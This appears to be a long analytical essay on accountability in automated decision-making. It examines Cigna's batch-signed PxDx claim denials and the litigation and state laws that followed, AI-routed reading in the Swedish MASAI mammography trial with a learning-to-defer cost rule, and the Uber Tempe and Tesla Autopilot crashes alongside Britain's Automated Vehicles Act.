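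A table of matching codes is an algorithm, but Cigna is right that it is far from an AI agent. This makes the case more useful for judging fixed checkpoints, because the software did the same thing every time, so nobody can attribute the quality of the review to unpredictable software.

Cigna's better argument is that the doctors did not need the file. In a *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) from a lawsuit, the company says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could then approve the denial. If Cigna covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill shows a different one, the mismatch may be enough to decide the claim. In the same report, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but does not give another.

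But if the mismatch alone is enough to refuse a claim, the doctor has no medical question to answer, and Cigna could have described the refusal as a coding decision. Cigna compares PxDx with the federal Medicare programme, which rejects some wrongly coded bills without a doctor. ProPublica notes that Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds, whereas Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was not medically necessary. His case also shows how a mismatch can lead to a wrong refusal, but one case can't show how often this happened. Neither ProPublica's article nor Cigna's rebuttal gives the number of wrongful denials or the number of times a medical director refused to sign.

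Appeals could correct some mistakes and might give patients the individual review that the first decision had lacked. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave the signature as the only review by a doctor for everyone else.

### The lawsuits against the company

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, and other patients brought a similar case in Connecticut that November. Both are proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The California patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) names two Cigna companies and up to fifty unidentified defendants, but none of the doctors who signed the denials. The patients want the court to stop Cigna from handling claims this way and make it return money it wrongly kept.

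Judge Dale Drozd let part of the California case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to deny the claims. Drozd found that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law required a licensed physician or other competent professional to make such denials. Drozd wrote that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

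At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that the doctors had worked this way. He also dismissed much of the case. Three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx on their insurance claims. He dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so a patient may be able to hold the company to its promise of a doctor's review without first proving that a proper review would have led to payment.

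The case was still undecided in August 2026, when both sides asked the court for more time in a joint stipulation. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath in sessions shared with the Connecticut case. The proposed timetable gave the patients until 29 October 2026 to seek the court's permission to represent a wider class. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

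The lawsuits so far don't fit the pattern of the moral crumple zone, because the patients are suing the company that built the process rather than the people nearest to the decision. This is partly because the main surviving claim rests on the legal duty of an employee benefit plan's administrator to follow the plan's terms, and Cigna had that duty.

### Laws on how doctors review denials

California responded to the use of software in insurance decisions with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the act covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI. An insurer therefore cannot avoid it by showing that its software is too simple to count as AI. A licensed professional must make an individual decision for each member of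 a health plan, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). A wilful violation by a health plan would be a crime, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, so the threat of punishment again falls on the organisation.

Several other states have prohibited insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. Nebraska did so in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Under this wording, an insurer using a system like PxDx could still argue that software was not the sole basis for a denial because a doctor signed it, even if the doctor added nothing to the decision.

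Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review every denial that involves medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and must not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the bill. Like the European rules on token review, the law covers how the review is done as well as whether there is a reviewer. It applies both to prior authorisations and to claims for treatment already given, the kind for which Cigna used PxDx.

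An earlier version of the Arizona bill prohibited the use of AI to deny claims on medical grounds. Its heading included the words "unprofessional conduct", which suggests that legislators considered exposing individual reviewers to professional discipline. The enacted version drops that heading and, according to the American Medical Association, requires individual review whatever tool the insurer uses.

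Two laws from 2026 specify what the reviewer must look at. Washington requires human reviewers to evaluate the patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendations and individual circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. But PYMNTS describes this as a rule about prior authorisation, so it may not apply to a system like PxDx. Indiana's law covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill. It bars insurers from downcoding a claim on medical grounds by automated means alone, without a person first reviewing the medical record, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*.

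An inspector can check Indiana's requirement fairly easily, because a system can log whether someone opened a record. Independent judgement is harder to verify, because even a doctor who spends four minutes on a case may still be copying a recommendation. Review time only settles extreme cases, such as a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds and has plainly not exercised independent judgement.

### Time, information and a reason to disagree

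The doctors would have needed more information as well as more time. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked basic information about the patient, such as race and gender. However long a doctor spent on van Terheyden's two codes, they could not have learned from them why his physician had ordered the test. Planted test cases, which help baggage screeners, would do little here unless the doctors could open the file, because a wrongful denial may look the same on the screen as a correct one.

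The doctors also had little reason to disagree with the software. Each month, Cigna sent them a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says it gives medical directors no incentive to deny claims, but a doctor who stopped to investigate would still have cleared fewer cases than colleagues who did not.

Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna for more than 15 years, described this pressure to Rucker and Armstrong. Her account concerns cases that nurses prepared for individual review, not those handled through PxDx. She checked the files and found serious mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury. In another, a nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed to be evaluated for epilepsy.

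Cigna put Day on an improvement plan in 2020 that required a productivity score of at least 70%, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. The reporters worked out a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the early 2022 spreadsheets:

*score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked*

A doctor who handled only prior authorisations would have to average about five minutes and forty seconds or less per case to score 70%. One who averaged six minutes would score 67% and fail. The formula gives no credit for catching a mistake. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee, said the formula might be inaccurate, and denied that it tied pay to denials or speed. It also said it expects thorough, independent reviews and does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

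If ProPublica's account of PxDx is correct, a medical director could not have justified an individual denial on medical grounds, because she knew almost nothing about the patient. It would still be fair to ask why she signed, because unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, she knew she had not properly reviewed the case. Day's experience suggests that insisting on a proper review could put a doctor's job at risk, which would partly excuse her signing.

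The people who designed PxDx have more to explain, because they chose which procedures went on the list and arranged for doctors to sign denials in batches. A former official who helped conceive the programme told ProPublica that the designers thought it might fall into a legal grey zone and sent it to Cigna's lawyers, who approved it. The designers had time to consider the risk and could have given the doctors the files or sent them fewer cases.

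## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: software decides how many doctors look

In the Swedish breast screening trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software directed doctors' work, as it did at Cigna, but these doctors looked at the evidence themselves and often disagreed with the software.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) read each one, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Most of this work goes into scans of women who have no cancer, and many countries have too few breast radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial of software that decides which scans need a second reader.

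### The routing rule

The software, Transpara, gives each scan a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The rule for using the score is short:

- One radiologist reads a scan that scores 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read a scan that scores 10, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
- The software flags roughly the riskiest 1% of scans as "extra high risk". The radiologists have instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

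The radiologist sees the score from the start. On scans that score 8 or more, the software also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologist first reads the image without the marks. If she is unsure, she can send the scan to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. If the software fails to process a scan, two radiologists read it as usual. Whatever the score, only radiologists decide whether to recall a woman.

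### Results for 105,915 women

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, recalls and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results after two years of follow-up. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

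| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
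| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51) with 44% fewer readings. They also recalled 8% more women, but that difference could be due to chance (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.17).

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening did not find and which were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so AI support passed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*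 (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

The last row of the table is stronger evidence of a benefit because that difference was statistically significant. Finding more harmless cancers at screening could inflate the difference, but the improvement held for invasive cancers, and Hernström and colleagues found three cases of the least aggressive kind of early cancer in each group.

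### Why the radiologist remains answerable

A radiologist in the trial could predict almost all of her role. She knew that she would read scans from a worklist and decide whether to recall each woman, using the images and the software's score. She could not know why the software had scored a particular scan 6 rather than 9. The software is a neural network whose makers used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it, and nobody can write down its reasoning as a rule. But she could know what her job was without understanding the score, because the hospital had written down what she should do with each one.

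She also had the time and experience to do it. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour, or one every 72 seconds, which is 60 times as long as the average ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The radiologists also used their authority to disagree with the software. It flagged 655 scans as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of these women, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, according to Hernström and colleagues.

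Other people can check her work afterwards because the hospital keeps the image. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. An expert who knows that a cancer developed will see it more easily than the first reader did, so a fair review would mix the image with normal ones before asking whether a careful radiologist should have noticed the cancer.

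The radiologist is more answerable for some parts of the patient's care than for others. Under the new rule, one radiologist reads a scan that scores 9, where two would have read it before the trial. If she misses a cancer that a colleague would probably have caught, she can explain how she read the image, but the people who set the threshold at 10 must explain why nobody else looked. Radiologists referred about the same share of scans to the joint meeting with AI (3.8%) as without it (3.7%), although the researchers had worried that reading alone would make them anxious and lead them to refer more.

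Lång and colleagues left the decision with radiologists partly for legal reasons. They considered this a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, while the legal status of software that reads scans alone was uncertain.

### Whether the score sways the reader

The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected a reader who knew that a scan was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and one who knew that it was high-risk to miss fewer cancers. The results for the first 80,000 women, about half of whom had AI-supported screening, show how different the groups of scans were:

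| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist who read only scans with scores of 1 to 7 would find a cancer about once every 100 hours. People are more likely to miss rare targets, as in baggage screening, and radiologists who see a low score also have less reason to expect a cancer. The six cancers they found may have been nearly all there were, or they may have missed others.

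Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false alarm rate as a sign that radiologists had not come to rely on the software to a harmful degree. But that rate only shows whether high scores made them recall too many healthy women. A radiologist who read less carefully because of a low score would miss cancers, and some of these would later appear as interval cancers. The overall interval cancer rate shows no sign of such harm, but the trial changed how many radiologists read each scan, showed them a score and marked suspicious areas all at once. The marks could have prevented enough misses to hide any that the low scores caused.

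Over-reliance could also grow with time. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results may encourage it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' increasing trust in the software may help explain why the gain in detection rose from 20% in the first report to 29% in the full trial. That trust could become a problem if the software got worse.

Radiologists can also make mistakes by overruling the software. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past scans from 50,000 women at two centres of Britain's National Health Service. When the software and a human reader disagreed, other radiologists made the final decision. They correctly overruled many of the software's false alarms, but they also overruled it for some women who later turned out to have cancer. A radiologist who overrules the software has made a decision she can explain,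 even if it was wrong.

### Other countries and other software

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Sweden also recalls unusually few women. In a Spanish programme that tested the same software, radiologists using the standard method recalled 4.8% of women, more than twice the Swedish rate.

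Studies in other countries have found similar gains, although they were not randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 scans when radiologists used AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These programmes used AI in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, combines MASAI and two other prospective studies into a single estimate but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions. In November 2026, England began a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

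A software update can also change the effect of a routing rule whose wording stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share for interval cancers did not improve, at 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer one. A hospital that kept the rule "two readers for a score of 10" would therefore send a different set of scans to the second reader after the update. The Swedish researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms to test later versions on them.

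### When to pass a case to a person

The MASAI rule is a simple deferral rule, the rule by which a system decides which cases to pass to a person. Researchers in a branch of machine learning called "learning to defer" have worked out a general version. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) presents a way to train a model that either makes a prediction or leaves the decision to an expert, and that takes account of where the expert is likely to be wrong. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also includes a fixed charge for consulting the expert. In its simplest form, the rule is to pass on a case when

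*m* × *C* > *h* × *C* + *t*

where:

- *m* is the probability that the machine gets this case wrong;
- *h* is the probability that the person gets it wrong;
- *C* is the cost of a wrong decision;
- *t* is the cost of the person's time.

The left side is the machine's expected loss from error. The right side is the person's expected loss from error plus the cost of asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) expresses the same idea, that consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces expected loss by more than the fee.

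Suppose that a wrong payment costs the finance manager's company £5,000 and that each question takes £10 of her time. The rule gives these results for three invoices:

| Invoice | *m* | *h* | Machine decides | Manager decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount above the order | 1% | 0.4% | £50 | £20 + £10 = £30 | Ask her |
| Routine delivery | 0.1% | 0.05% | £5 | £2.50 + £10 = £12.50 | Pay |
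| Late fee under Irish law | 3% | 4% | £150 | £200 + £10 = £210 | Do not ask her |

The machine's confidence is lowest for the late fee, but under the rule that question does not go to the manager, because she is even more likely to get it wrong. A system that referred every uncertain case to her would send her a question she cannot answer, and she might then take the blame for the result. A company could apply the same calculation to a lawyer, who would have a lower *h* and a higher *t*.

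A single figure for *C* is a simplification. In breast screening, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall, so a programme would need a separate figure for each. Whoever chooses these figures can reasonably be asked to justify them. For example, the Swedish radiologists spent roughly 600 hours reading the scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the value of an earlier diagnosis and on what else the radiologists could have done with the time.

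### Confident errors

The machine can only estimate the true value of *m*. If the estimate is too high, the machine sends the manager an unnecessary question and wastes £10. If the estimate is far too low, the manager may never see a case that she should have decided.

The fraudster's neat invoice, which an AI agent would pay without asking anyone, is an example of this. Suppose the true probability that the agent is wrong to pay it is 40%, but the agent estimates 0.1%. It calculates an expected cost of £5, which is less than the £10 it would cost to ask the manager even if she never made a mistake, so it pays the invoice. The true expected cost of letting the agent decide was £2,000. If the manager had a 5% chance of missing the fraud, the expected cost of asking her would have been £260, including her time.

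With these figures, the manager never receives an invoice if the machine's estimate of *m* is below 0.2% (*t* divided by *C*). Better training for her would not help, and the problem would not show up in her record, since she could catch every bad invoice she receives while the company loses money on the ones she never sees.

In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, including those the software scored low. But software and radiologists can miss the same cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports on women who had had breast surgery or had markers left in the breast after a biopsy. Eighteen of them developed cancer after a normal screening result. The software had given only one of their scans a high score and had given eight a low score. Doctors found ten of the cancers through MRI or CT scans, so some may have been hard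 for anyone to see on a mammogram.

### Scans that nobody reads

A Spanish trial tested letting software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran in Córdoba with 31,301 women and published in 2026. They used the same version of Transpara as in MASAI. The software classed scans with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. For comparison, two radiologists without AI also read every scan.

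The AI method cut the number of readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard double reading. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this met the trial's standard for recalls, but the relative increase was 14.8%, well above the 5% margin that OncoDaily gives.

The software cleared 19,917 scans alone, and 11 of them showed cancers that the standard readers found. Nine of the 11 were tomosynthesis scans, which produce a three-dimensional image of the breast. The researchers knew about the missed cancers only because two radiologists had read every scan for comparison. In ordinary use, the screening programme would have told all 11 women that their scans were normal, and nobody would have known about the cancers until a later screening or a symptom.

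The proportions of missed cancers are small in other data too. In Córdoba, the 11 cancers were 4.4% of the 252 that either method found. If the Swedish programme had left scans with scores of 1 to 7 to the software, it would have missed the six cancers that single readers found among the first 80,000 women, or 2.5% of those found with AI support. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans in which a similar approach would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Some evidence supports using software as the only reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.04.

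A programme could therefore find more cancers overall by leaving some scans to software. But if the software missed a woman's cancer, she could not ask a radiologist to explain the reading. No radiologist would have received her scan, so it would be unfair to blame the one on duty. The people who bought the system and decided that a score of 7 was low enough to leave to software should answer to her. They made that choice in advance, with time to study the expected number of misses, so it is fair to ask them to defend it.

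Those officials would also need a way to discover misses after the trial ends. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software's performance. Having a radiologist read a small random sample of the scans the software cleared would reveal little. In Córdoba, a 2% sample would have been about 400 scans and, at the rate the trial found, would probably have contained no cancers. A programme can learn more by checking the cancer registry for every woman the software cleared, but the results take about two years to arrive.

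## Taking over from a self-driving car: the Tempe crash and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

A radiologist in the Swedish trial worked through a list and decided on each scan as she reached it. The person behind the wheel of a self-driving car also knows her job beforehand, which is to take control when the car cannot handle a situation, but she does not know when she will have to do it. This arrangement failed in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night.

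The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not decide who is liable. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the car's record of what its software detected before the crash.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person inside. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was going nearly 45 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. The software tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian.

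| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
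| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from the type of object: a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and an unknown object would stay still. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators they routinely met such pedestrians.

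At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the pause, the system would check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

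When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed the system to sound an alarm and slow gently in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez turned the steering wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radar would interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

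### What the operator could have done

Uber's system could warn its operator properly about some problems. If the car was about to leave the area Uber had mapped, the system sounded an early alert, then a second one, and slowed the car if the operator did not respond. On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

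The software could give that kind of warning only when it detected a situation it couldn't handle. For most of the time it was tracking Herzberg, it predicted no collision, so nothing would have triggered a warning. An invoice agent makes the same kind of error when it pays a fraudster's neat invoice without flagging it for review. Vasquez therefore had to notice the danger herself, and Uber told its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake.

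She had completed Uber's three-week training course, which included practice with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, some of them crossing away from a crosswalk. She had since driven the route 73 times with the system in control.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to start responding. The road came out of a curve just before the crash site, and drivers in a curve do not usually look far outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. An operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

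That seems right, but the margin was small. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misread an object. An attentive operator who saw Herzberg would have had about two seconds after the curve to realize that the car was not going to slow down and then brake, with no signal from the car that anything was wrong.

A camera facing Vasquez showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and the final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she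 had not touched it.

### Uber's decisions about staffing

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver and installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. This allowed the company to put more cars on the road. The NTSB pointed out that the change removed a second observer, whose presence had also reminded the driver to pay attention. The driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

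Uber could check how its operators were coping alone because every car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

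The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. But it also described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. An employer that relies on people for a task they do badly can expect some of them to fail, even if it cannot predict which ones.

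Uber's changes after the crash show how much it could have done beforehand. It put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It removed the one-second pause and kept Volvo's emergency brakes on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its updated software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

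### A conviction for the operator

Because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the case so that the local office could consider other charges, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and shut down its testing in Arizona soon after the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

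Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports. Her lawyers said that the television programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, but that she was looking at a work phone on her knee, which showed a messaging program that Uber's employees used. If they were right, her employer's software had distracted her, although she still was not watching the road.

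The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber had also given her the second operator's task, though she was not doing it when the car hit Herzberg. Her lawyer argued that, with nobody beside her, a crash was a question of "not if but when".

It was fair to demand an explanation from Vasquez because she knew what Uber expected of her, had the training and authority to do it, and would probably have had time to act. That gave her more control than the people Elish describes in moral crumple zones. The way the consequences were divided is harder to defend. Uber answered to some extent through the settlement and the public investigation, but the NTSB can only make recommendations, and no criminal court examined the decisions to remove the second operator and the automatic brakes. The people who made those decisions had months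 to consider them, while Vasquez had to act within seconds.

### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and the maker of his car, as a federal jury in Miami had to do in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

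In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total came to $243 million, even though the jury found the driver twice as responsible.

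The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features that it lacked. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists them:

- a block on using Autopilot in places like the one where the crash happened;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

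The Chamber and its allies reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. They add that braking for obstacles beside the road would cause false alarms, which might lead to rear-end collisions. Uber gave a similar reason for its one-second pause. The Chamber and its allies also stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have saved him from his own recklessness.

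McGee's use of the accelerator is a strong point in Tesla's favour, because it means he was partly driving the car himself. The argument that everyone knew drivers had to pay attention is a weaker defence of the design. Uber's operators had far more training than an ordinary Tesla owner, and Uber still caught 18 of them using their phones. A manufacturer can expect some customers to do the same, so a jury can reasonably ask what it did about that risk.

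Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict on 20 February 2026. She said the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. If the limit applied to Tesla's share of that award, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

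### What a British car must do before it hands over

Britain has tried to settle such questions before a crash happens. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows a minister, the Secretary of State, to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car and McGee's Tesla both needed someone to watch the road, so neither would have qualified. British law would still treat a person in Vasquez's seat as an ordinary driver.

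An authorised car may still need a person for part of a journey, for example when it leaves a motorway. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. She sits where she can take control but is not driving. If the car needs her, it issues a transition demand, a request that she take control by the end of a set period. Under section 7, the Secretary of State must impose requirements designed to secure five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

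- Anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge, including a person with a disability, can perceive the demand.
- The period is long enough for her to prepare to take control and then take it.
- The car continues to drive itself safely and legally during that period.
- The car alerts her again when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with the situation if she has not taken over by then.

Uber's car would have failed most of this test in the last seconds before the crash. The alarm was audible but came too late for anyone to act on. The car was already on course to hit Herzberg, so it was not driving safely in the meantime, and it had no safe fallback.

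The last requirement matters most for fairness to the user. She might have fainted or fallen asleep, or be slow to respond, and if the car can stop safely without her, other people's lives don't depend on her. Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the self-driving standard. It must be reputable, competent and adequately funded. The Act provides for fines and other sanctions against these organisations, and makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information about safety.

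### When the user becomes responsible again

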